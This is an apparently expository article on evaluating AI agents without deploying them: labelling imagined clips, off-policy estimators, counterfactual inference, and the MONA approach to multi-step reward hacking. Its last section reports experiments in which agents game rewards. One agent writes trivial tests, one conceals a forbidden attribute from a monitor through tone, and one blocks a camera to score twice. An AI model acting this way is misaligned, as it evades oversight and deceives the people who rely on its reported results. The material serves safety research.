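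In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues at the University of Southampton let the user drive inside the world model instead of having ReQueST synthesise the clips. In their version of the car racing game, ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computation to synthesise one 50-step clip, while the user waited. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each, including deliberate trips onto the grass, provided all the clips, and these were more varied than the ones ReQueST had synthesised.

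The user then compared pairs of clips. The program first asked whether each clip was safe, and asked for a preference only if both were. The answers became a target μ for the probability that the first clip is better:

| Answer | μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe, and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
| Both are safe, and the second is better | 0.25 |
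| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

The reward model predicts this probability as exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives the two clips. To match a target of 0.75, R₁ has to exceed R₂ by ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite difference matches the target of 1 for a safe clip paired with an unsafe one, so training keeps pushing their rewards further apart. The reason for a preference, which the paper calls a justification, therefore gives safety more weight than speed.

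The safety questions added less than a second per comparison. The resulting agent drove on the grass significantly less than an agent trained on preferences alone, but it also earned a significantly lower return because it slowed down for bends. The method doesn't make the whole process safe, because the world model had learned from 600 real episodes of the game, some of which deliberately included unsafe driving.

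A second person with similar experience labelled the same pairs. Leaving out pairs that either person had skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of those between safe clips. That pattern is reassuring because the reward model tolerated errors about pairs of safe clips much better. It still worked after the researchers corrupted 60% of those answers. With wrong answers about unsafe clips, it was somewhat robust up to an error rate of about 10%, but eventually failed.

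Some recent robot systems don't use a person to label imagined behaviour. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), a classifier marks each imagined step as solved or not. The rollout stops once the classifier's confidence that the task is solved exceeds 0.90, so that the policy can't keep collecting reward for a finished task. The researchers didn't train a reward model for one of their world models because that world model was too inaccurate for optimising a policy.

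### What a person cannot tell from a clip

A clip may leave out facts that determine whether an outcome matters, such as whether "backups_old" has a second copy, and the labeller can't recover them by watching more carefully. An interface could display the missing fact next to the clip, but the world model may have generated it without evidence. In a second version of the arena, Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to keep the agent away from certain red blocks. When no block was visible in the first frame, the world model placed blocks arbitrarily.

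The reward model in that study also lacked history. It received one frame at a time, and a single frame can't show that an apple was there a moment ago. The researchers therefore programmed a bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple vanished. The agent also learned to trigger the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

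Whether a clip shows good behaviour can depend on what the agent does after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a safe path worth 0 and a risky path that leads to a second choice, worth either +10 or −10. If the agent gets the second choice wrong with probability p, the risky path is worth 10 − 20p, which beats the safe path only if p is below one half. A labeller whose clips stop before the second choice has to guess p, and the relevant p is the agent's error rate after training, which nobody knows yet.

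To see whether people make such guesses, the researchers showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that drove well and others a video of one that crashed. Both groups then compared the same kinds of clips, choosing between a faster drive and a more cautious one. The 46 people who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often than the 46 who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. A control group of 46 who saw neither video did not differ significantly from either group. Still, the study suggests that two people who want the same outcome can label a clip differently because they expect different behaviour from the agent.

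People can spot a scene that dissolves into coloured noise. Kazantzidis and colleagues let users skip such clips, and Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to rate them 0. Simulator errors that look real are harder to handle. Apples sometimes disappeared as the agent approached and reappeared when it backed away, and contractors were told to treat a returning apple as a new one. This keeps the label consistent with the video, although an eaten apple in the real arena does not come back.

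How realistic an imagined clip must be depends on what the label is for. If the label teaches a reward model which *states* are good, the clip doesn't have to show something that would really happen. A picture of an agent at the edge of a cliff deserves a low rating even if no action would have led there, which is why ReQueST could use impossible jumps in the navigation task. If the label rates an *action*, the clip has to show that action's real consequences. When a world model shows a grasp succeeding that would really fail, a person will correctly say that the video shows a success, and the action will get the wrong label. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) addresses this by training a judge of imagined robot videos on the results of matching runs in a conventional simulator. The judge can learn that some convincing videos correspond to failed attempts, which a person can't learn from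 the videos alone.

People may also miss some dangers even in a perfect video. The distance between the red blocks determined the agent's reward, so the agent could tamper with its reward by moving them. Contractors could easily see the agent touch a block, but Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that no human viewer would notice.

### Splitting a budget between the simulator and the labels

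A team can spend money on more recordings for the world model or on more labels. Timor and colleagues derive the best split from the error bound in the previous section, which has a dynamics term and a reward term. They assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples:

ε_dyn = A_d × N_dyn^(−α) and ε_rew = A_r × N_rew^(−β)

For a fixed budget, with costs c_dyn and c_rew per sample, the bound is smallest when

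N_dyn / N_rew = (α / β) × [γ L_r (1 + L_π) / (1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))] × (c_rew / c_dyn) × (ε_dyn / ε_rew)

This is easier to use in terms of money. Multiplying both sides by c_dyn / c_rew gives

spending on dynamics / spending on labels = (α × dynamics term) / (β × reward term)

At this point, moving a dollar between dynamics and labels no longer helps. Spending 1% more on dynamics lowers the dynamics term by about α%, and spending 1% more on labels lowers the label term by about β%.

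In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues measured α = 0.11 and β = 0.96. Doubling the data therefore cut the reward error almost in half but the dynamics error by only 7%. The dynamics error probably fell more slowly because the world model has to predict a whole state, while the reward model predicts one number.

Suppose that spending $1,000 on the world model and $1,000 on labels gives the error terms from the earlier example, 0.59 for dynamics and 0.5 for reward, and that both terms then shrink with these exponents. The best split puts about $1,600 of a $2,000 budget into labels, but only about $31,000 of a $100,000 budget. Labels reduce error quickly at first, but once the reward error is small, most of the remaining error comes from the world model.

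These proportions shouldn't be taken literally. In a different set of control problems, both exponents were close to 1. The formula is also based on a loose bound, and with worst-case constants it overstated the best ratio of dynamics samples to labels about 2,000-fold in those problems. When measured sensitivities replaced the constants, the median prediction error was within about 5% in simple nonlinear test cases. But measuring the sensitivities requires evaluating the policy under deliberately altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

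A more practical approach is to retrain with part of each dataset and see which reduction lowers performance more. Rahtz and colleagues ran such tests. The agent stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches, so extra labelling would probably have been wasted. The world model kept improving up to about 100,000 trajectories, far more than the 15,000 that the contractors had recorded.

### Many noisy labels or a few accurate ones

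Labels also differ in quality, and a team can pay for a quick look at many rollouts or a careful review of a few. Timor and colleagues analyse this choice for REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them.

Suppose each reward label has a random error with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the behaviour and of the other errors. Their Theorem 2 shows that the policy update then still points in the right direction on average. The errors only make it more variable, adding at most

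σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

to its variance, where K is the number of labelled rollouts, H is their length and W² measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If labelling a rollout costs c, a budget B pays for K = B / c rollouts, so the added variance is proportional to c × σ². The better kind of label is the one with the smaller product.

For example, a quick label that costs $1 and has a variance of 4 has a cost times variance of 4. A careful label that costs $10 and has a variance of 1 has a product of 10, so the quick label is the better choice. If the careful label's variance were 0.2, its product would be 2 and it would be the better choice. Paying ten times as much per label is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance more than tenfold.

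The rule also applies to asking several people about the same rollout. Averaging five independent labels divides the variance by five and multiplies the cost by five, so the product of the two stays the same. Having the five people label five different rollouts is better, because it also averages out the differences between rollouts (assuming more rollouts are easy to generate).

None of this helps with bias, an error that goes in the same direction every time. Take the deletion of the backup folder, whose average value is 0.3. One group of labellers knows about the possible loss but is erratic, with labels that average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 1. Another group watches clips that end after a week, before anyone misses the files. Their labels average 1.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The typical error of the average of n labels, measured as the root mean square, is √(1/n)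 for the erratic group and √(0.01/n + 0.7²) for the other:

| Labels averaged | Erratic but unbiased | Consistent but biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.70 |

A single label from the biased group is closer to the truth than one from the erratic group, but with three or more labels from each, the erratic group's average is closer. The bias also changes the decision if asking the user first is worth 0.7 after the penalty for interrupting. With enough labels, the erratic group's average will favour asking. The biased group's average favours deletion, and collecting more labels only makes that wrong answer look more certain.

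Timor and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policy updates, where the squared error is the sum of a variance that shrinks as K grows and a bias term that doesn't. The bias term is zero if the bias adds the same amount to every policy's return. For example, rating every step 0.7 too high does no harm when all rollouts have the same length, but overrating only deletions does.

Comparing labellers with each other can reveal random errors but can miss a bias they share. The two people in the Southampton study watched the same clips from the same world model. If a clip wrongly showed the car staying on the road, both would probably have called it safe.

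## Estimating outcomes from records of other actions

Many teams have logs of what happened when an older agent handled similar tasks. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how well another would do, without a simulator and without running the new policy. But the result is an average over many cases, and its accuracy depends on how often the older agent did what the new one would do.

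Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older agent archives an old folder with probability 0.8 and deletes it with probability 0.2. A proposed new agent would archive with probability 0.1 and delete with probability 0.9. The log covers ten folders, each labeled 1 for a good outcome or 0 for a bad one. The older agent archived eight, four with good outcomes, and deleted two, one with a good outcome.

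### Reweighting the log

Let π_b be the recorded policy, π_e the new one, and R(s, a) the average label for action a in state s. The value of the new policy in that state is

v = Σₐ π_e(a|s) R(s, a)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_b(a|s) gives

v = Σₐ π_b(a|s) × [π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)] × R(s, a)

This is an average over the recorded policy's actions, which the log does contain, with each label multiplied by the ratio in brackets. That ratio is the importance weight, ρ. Importance sampling estimates the average from the N records:

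V_IS = (1/N) Σᵢ ρᵢ rᵢ

An archived folder has a weight of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, because the new policy would archive much less often. A deleted folder has a weight of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The estimate is therefore (4 × 0.125 + 1 × 4.5) / 10 = 0.5.

The one good deletion contributes 0.45 of that 0.5. If it had gone badly, the estimate would be 0.05, and if the other deletion had also gone well, it would be 0.95. The effective sample size measures this dependence on a few records:

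(Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ² = 10² / 40.625 ≈ 2.5

Roughly speaking, the ten records are worth two or three records of the new policy itself.

Chance can also put too many or too few deletions in the log. Suppose the log held six archived folders, three with good outcomes, and four deleted folders, two with good outcomes. Both actions still succeed half the time, but the ordinary importance sampling estimate rises to (3 × 0.125 + 2 × 4.5) / 10 = 0.94. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which gives 9.375 / 18.75 = 0.5. It has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows, but its estimate always stays within the range of the labels. If all ten outcomes had been good, ordinary importance sampling would have given a success rate of 188%.

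The outcomes of long tasks are much harder to estimate, because the weights of successive actions multiply. Five deletions in a row have a weight of 4.5⁵, or about 1,845. The new policy would make five deletions in a row 59% of the time and the older agent once in 3,125 tries, so a log of 1,000 five-step tasks has a 73% chance of containing no example. In this example, each extra step divides the effective sample size by about four, so 1,100 recorded five-step tasks have an effective sample size of about one.

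A variant called per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the weights of the actions up to that point. This helps with early rewards but not with a loss that appears at the end.

### What has to be true of the log

The method assumes the analyst knows how likely the older agent was to choose each action. If the older agent really deleted with probability 0.1, the correct weight for a deletion is 9, twice the weight used above.

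It also assumes overlap (or common support), meaning that the older agent sometimes took every action the new one might take. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) explains that when this assumption fails, importance sampling in effect counts every unsupported action as worth zero. If the older agent never deleted anything and half its archived folders had good outcomes, the new policy's estimated value would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, regardless of what deletion does. The error is worse on a scale where harm is negative, because a missing action then counts as harmless. A monitor that blocks every deletion leaves this gap in the log.

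The third assumption is that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose the older agent could see whether another drive held a second copy, deleted only folders that had one, and left this fact out of its log. Every recorded deletion would look safe. A new agent that deleted without checking would destroy the only copy one time in ten, and a longer log would not reveal the problem. The assumption holds if the older agent chose its actions at random, with probabilities that depended only on facts in the log. Engineers can arrange this in advance if random choices are acceptable.

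Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that a hidden cause can make these estimates misleading. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a treatment policy that had access to each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. They then removed both facts from the records and trained a new policy on the rest. Weighted importance sampling gave the new policy a better estimated outcome than the recorded one, but the new policy did worse when they ran it on 1,000 newly simulated patients.

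### Adding a reward model

The direct method fits a reward model R̂ to the log, uses it to predict the label of each action, and averages the predictions using the new policy's probabilities. It has no large weights, but nothing corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of deletions and 50% of archivings go well, while the true rate for both is 50%. The direct method then gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

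The doubly robust estimator starts from that prediction and uses the real outcomes to correct it:

V_DR = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π_e(a|sᵢ) R̂(sᵢ, a) + ρᵢ (rᵢ − R̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

In the original log, the good deletion scored 0.3 above its prediction and the bad one scored 0.7 below, for a total error of −0.4. The errors for archived folders cancel out. Multiplying −0.4 by 4.5 and dividing by the ten records gives −0.18, which lowers the estimate from 0.68 to 0.5.

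The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the reward model is correct. If the weights are correct, the correction averages Σₐ π_e(a|s)(R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)), which is exactly the model's error. If the reward model is correct, the differences between labels and predictions average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

A method that is right on average can still give an inaccurate estimate from a single log. For the log with four deletions, the doubly robust estimate is 0.32 with the flawed reward model and would be 0.5 with a correct one. The 0.32 is still well off, though it is closer to 0.5 than the 0.94 from importance sampling. In doubly robust estimation, the large weights multiply the reward model's errors instead of the whole label, so the estimate varies less when the model is good. The weights still multiply any random variation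 in the outcomes.

For tasks with several steps, fitted Q evaluation trains a model to estimate the action value introduced in the first section. For each recorded step, it adds the reward received to the model's current prediction of the next state's value under the new policy. It trains the model to predict these sums, recomputes them with the updated model, and repeats until the predictions settle. The method needs no importance weights, but its predictions for the next state depend on the actions the new policy would choose. If the log has few examples of those actions, the predictions can be wrong, and each round can pass the errors back to earlier steps.

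### Asking experts about the actions nobody took

All these methods work poorly for actions with few or no records. An expert can fill some of the gaps. For example, a clinician might look at a patient who received one dose and estimate what would have happened with another. The clinician's estimate is an opinion, but it can improve an estimate built from measurements.

Simply adding guesses to the log as extra records is a mistake, even if the guesses are correct. Tang and Wiens use an example with two equally common kinds of case. The first kind earns 1 and the second earns 0, whatever the action, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log contains one case of each kind, and an expert correctly says that the untaken action in the first case would also have earned 1. If this guess is added as a third record, two of the three records come from the first kind of case, and the estimate for a new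 policy rises to 2/3.

Their method, counterfactual-augmented importance sampling, gives each case a total weight of 1 to divide between the real outcome and the guesses. If an expert has rated every untaken action and the shares are equal, the estimate for one case simplifies to

π_e(a|s) r + Σ π_e(ã|s) g(ã)

where r is the real label, the sum runs over the untaken actions ã, and g(ã) is the guess for each. Suppose archiving a folder went well, and an expert gives deletion a 0.5 chance of going well. That case contributes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. No weight exceeds 1, so a single record can no longer dominate. But nine tenths of the weight is now on the guess. If experts rate deletion 0.2 too high, the estimate will on average be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144 too high, because 80% of the records are of archived folders and have a guess in place of the deletion.

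In tasks with several steps, the expert has to estimate everything that would follow the untaken action if the *new* policy then took over. Tang and Wiens doubt that clinicians could do this, so they also tested guesses that assume the recorded policy carries on. They used 50 sets of 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, with returns from −1 for death to +1 for discharge:

| Guesses used | Typical error | Effective sample size | Rank correlation with true values |
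|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 |
| Perfect guesses, added as extra records | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Perfect guesses, with shared weights | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 |
| Guesses that assume the recorded policy carries on | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 |
| The same guesses after a correction estimated from the log | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 |

These are best cases, because the study used simulated annotators instead of clinicians and took their guesses from the simulated policies' value functions. It shows how much accurate guesses would help, but not whether people can make them. Adding random noise to the guesses did little harm, even with a standard deviation of 1. As with the labels in the previous section, averaging reduces independent errors but not shared bias.

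### Which estimator survives bad guesses

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) combines expert guesses with the doubly robust estimator. That estimator has two parts, the reward model's prediction and the correction from real outcomes, and the guesses can be added to either part or both.

Only the first version remains unbiased when the guesses are biased. If experts rate deletion 0.2 too high, the reward model learns to predict 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the real deletions in the log then correct the overestimate, as in the calculation above. In the other two versions, the correction also treats the guesses as real outcomes, so a biased guess counts as evidence that the biased prediction was right. Both versions have the same bias as the method of Tang and Wiens, 0.144 in this example.

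Noisy guesses don't bias the first version either. They can make its estimates vary more, but in the simulated experiments this effect was small.

The guarantee requires known action probabilities and overlap, meaning the real records must include the actions being evaluated. If the older agent never deleted a folder, there are no real deletions to correct the reward model, and the estimate for deletion depends entirely on what the experts said. For untried actions, even the version that otherwise remains accurate despite bad guesses is, like every other version, only as accurate as the guesses.

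Even for actions with records, more guesses are not always better. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out when a guess reduces the error of the first CANDOR version. For a single action, and ignoring interactions with guesses about other actions, the first guess does no harm if

ε² ≤ (1 − π_b) × [ (n + 1)σ² / n − Δ ]

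Here ε is the bias of the guesses, π_b the probability that the recorded policy takes the action, n the number of real outcomes available to fit the reward model, σ² the variance of those outcomes, and Δ the extra variance of the guesses.

For deletion, π_b is 0.2 and σ² is 0.25. Suppose the experts have a bias of 0.2 and their guesses vary as much as the real outcomes, so Δ = 0. According to the formulas, every additional guess helps when there are two real deletions. With 200 real deletions, the best number of guesses is about three, because beyond that the harm from the bias outweighs the benefit of the extra data.

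The researchers used these rules to spend a fixed budget. Compared with using no guesses, this reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a synthetic clinical task and by 10.77% in an education task where language models supplied the guesses. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by only about 11% and 6%.

### Letting language models do the guessing

CANDOR also tested guesses from OpenAI's language model o1, using hospital records of patients who received potassium through a drip. The test used patients without kidney disease to estimate how well doctors' dosing worked for patients with it. With 100 guesses, the version that put them only in the reward model had the lowest error of all the estimators. Tang and Wiens's method had the highest, which suggests that o1's guesses were biased.

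In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with five language models and added a second treatment, concentrated saline for low sodium. Each model read a summary of the patient and a passage on which facts matter, then predicted the blood level after a different dose. A fixed formula converted the prediction into a reward between 0 and 1. The models had similar accuracy, and all predicted potassium better than sodium. The predictions improved the estimates most when the new policy differed greatly from the recorded one. When the two policies were nearly identical, the estimates were already accurate without any predictions. After a certain number, more predictions helped little.

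The team measured the models' accuracy on the doses patients actually received, since only those have known results. But the guesses that matter are about other doses, and a model could be less accurate on these, especially if doctors avoided them for a reason. The researchers also used the direct method, because they had to estimate both policies from the records and didn't trust the resulting weights. The direct method lacks the correction that protects the best version of CANDOR from biased guesses.

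Another weakness is that both studies check their estimates by treating the average outcome of a different group of patients as the new policy's true value. Patients with kidney disease may respond differently to the same dose, so the error can reflect differences between patients as well as between policies.

### Logs of language-model agents

For language models, importance weights become extreme much faster than in the folder example. A model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. If a new model gives each token in a 500-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight of the whole answer is 1.05⁵⁰⁰, or about 40 billion.

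*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the original model gave the trained agent's individual actions about the same probability as its own. But over whole successful trajectories, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228. If this is a natural logarithm, the weight is around 10⁹⁹. The original model's logs would almost never contain such a trajectory, even though each step looks ordinary.

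*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard estimators on four agent benchmarks covering question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The likelihood ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers also built a world model, ADWM, from the logs. The agent under test acts inside it, and a reward model scores the result. The table shows how well each method ranked the policies in six tests, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is a completely reversed one.

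| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |

On average, importance sampling did worse than guessing. The positive figure for weighted importance sampling is weak evidence that the method works, because the researchers attribute its apparent successes to ties between numbers too small for the computer to represent.

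ADWM's figure is encouraging, but the tests were narrow. In five of the six, the researchers ranked only five policies, which they made from one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. Telling these apart is probably easier than comparing two competent agents. With so few policies, even a correlation of 0.90 had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.00. The study also measured only rankings, so an overseer couldn't use its results to decide whether an agent is safe enough to deploy.

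ADWM also steers its generated observations towards futures in which the tested agent's actions are likely. This steering seems to help with ranking, since removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30 in a single run. But it could also distort the estimated values, because in a real shop the page that loads after a click doesn't depend on what the agent would do next.

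Estimates for single answers can avoid likelihoods. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses human labels for an older model's answers to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers. A group of small language models first judges all the answers. The method then represents each answer's meaning as a vector and gives more weight to labelled answers that resemble the new model's. It uses the weighted gap between human and automatic labels to correct the automatic score.

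On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the new method's estimate of GPT-4's win rate was off by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on how it combined the judges. The doubly robust estimator was off by 9 to 13 points and importance sampling by 41. A single much larger judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was off by 15. The new method also had the lowest average error on a second benchmark, but its errors there were larger (7 to 10 points) and varied a lot between runs.

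The approach assumes that the judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. This assumption is risky for an agent's actions. A command that deletes "backups_old" looks much like one that deletes "backups", but one of them may destroy the only copy. Liu and colleagues decided against a ready-made text representation for a related reason. Two observations that differ only by a "not" can have nearly the same vector but lead to entirely different results.

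### Why one case is harder than an average

Everything above estimates averages. A log says much less about the counterfactual outcome of one particular case.

Even a very long log may not show whether a different action would have gone well for a particular folder. Suppose the log establishes that archiving and deletion each go well for exactly half of all folders, and that the older agent archived one folder with a good outcome. It could be that half of all folders contain nothing anyone needs, and both actions go well for these and badly for the rest. Deleting this folder would then certainly have gone well. It could also be that half of the users need their files and the other half need the files gone, so archiving goes well only for the first group and deletion only for the second. Deleting this folder would then certainly have gone badly. Both cases produce the same log, and even a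 randomised experiment could not distinguish them.

This is the identification problem from the first section. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate it with four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under the recorded action | Probability under the other action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Suppose a hidden number between 0 and 1 determines the outcome. Each outcome occupies a stretch of that range as long as its probability, and the stretches are laid end to end. If the recorded action led to outcome 2, the hidden number lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, the same number gives outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. The order doesn't affect the probabilities, so no data can show which order is right.

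The first answer is odd because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with an assumption called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the observed outcome. In the example, this leaves outcomes 2 and 4, with any split of probability between them still possible.

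To get a number, they assume a causal model called the Gumbel-max model. It gives every outcome j a random bonus gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution and selects the outcome with the largest log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j under the action taken. To answer a question about one case, an analyst samples bonuses consistent with the observed outcome, then reuses them with the other action's probabilities. In the example, this gives a 77% chance that the outcome would still have been 2 and a 23% chance that it would have been 4. Both percentages depend on the choice of model.

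In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) compute the range of counterfactual probabilities across all causal models that fit the data. In one small example, the Gumbel-max model gives two counterfactual outcomes probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Without extra assumptions, each probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The researchers then assume stability, and also that a possible outcome which did not occur cannot become more likely in the counterfactual case. With the same data, these assumptions fix the probabilities at exactly 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out the Gumbel-max answer.

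These calculations treat the ordinary probabilities as known, but in practice they are estimated from a limited log. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) widen the ranges to allow for this uncertainty as well. They then look for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough expected result under every model in those ranges.

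The problem is smaller when little is left to chance, as when an engineer tries a command on a cloned disk.

Oberst and Sontag use their single-case answers to choose which cases an expert should review. According to their model, about 10% of the simulated patients in the sepsis example died but would probably have survived under the new policy. They reviewed one of these patients using glucose readings that the model had not been given, and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

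## Approving a plan by foresight or after a simulated outcome

Records don't help much with a plan that no agent has tried, so an overseer may have to judge the plan itself, either as written or after seeing a prediction of its outcome. Two papers from January 2025 disagree about which is safer. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues argue that an overseer should approve actions without seeing their results, because an agent can learn to produce results that only look good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that an evaluator should see a simulated result first, because an assistant can learn to raise false expectations.

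Both teams used models that were small or are now old. The *MONA* experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the *RLHS* experiments trained Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Later studies have tested parts of each approach.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Sometimes a single action is enough. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets only multi-step hacks.

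Suppose an agent cleans up the nearly full disk from the first section in two steps. It lists the files that must survive, then deletes other files to free space, and a program checks that every listed file is still there. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an overseer gives a thorough list 0.8 and a short one 0.6. The cleanup then scores 0.5 after a thorough list, because there is less to delete, and 1.0 after a short one.

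Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of both steps. The short list earns 1.6 in total and the thorough one 1.3, so the agent learns to write short lists. MONA trains each step on that step's reward alone:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ [ r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a) ]

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the foresight approval introduced in the first section. The agent now compares 0.8 with 0.6 and writes the thorough list. Engineers can cut each recorded trajectory into one-step episodes and run the usual training update.

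Foresight approval must not depend on observed results. So an overseer may read the agent's explanation or spend weeks researching the likely consequences, but may not run the action to see what happens, or score earlier steps by working backwards from the final result. If the overseer raised the short list's score of 0.6 after seeing how much space the cleanup freed, the agent would again have an incentive to write short lists.

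Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and current rewards, but none to influence later ones. The agent therefore still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks, because the first step of a hack might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might have goals that this training did not give it.

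### Three experiments

The first experiment resembles the disk example. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then a program to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent handled a sorting problem by repeating one test ten times with a list that was already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every test. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the held-out problems, MONA agents scored lower on the reward used in training, but their programs did better on independent tests.

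The scoring gave ten copies of a correct test as much credit as ten varied ones. MONA therefore removed the incentive to write weak tests but added none to write thorough ones. The good result probably depended partly on how the model wrote tests before this training.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the balance of income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

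Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, which meant "reject" in this data, than when the applicant was Welsh. Its reward fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference. (In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject.)

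The third experiment used a small grid where an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in one box, as intended. With this approval, the one-step MONA agent also pushed in one box, while agents that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera. In a version with neural networks, the researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior, so the method can work even if the agent has already discovered the trick.

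Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for the neural-network version from data released by Farquhar and colleagues. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

### How good the approval has to be

An overseer's foresight is never as good as the value function of a policy that already does the task correctly. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the grid and varied how many steps of real reward the agent planned over. With more noise, one-step agents did the task less reliably. A longer planning horizon compensated for poor approval, but beyond some length the agent learned to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

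That is encouraging, but the researchers could identify the safe horizons because they knew which hack to look for. An overseer who didn't know that would have to guess. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval.

Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. The reward was the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, one for whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and one for whether it belonged to hacking. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that rarely completes anything has little opportunity to hack, so it's unclear whether the learned approval was safe or just too weak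 to teach the agent much.

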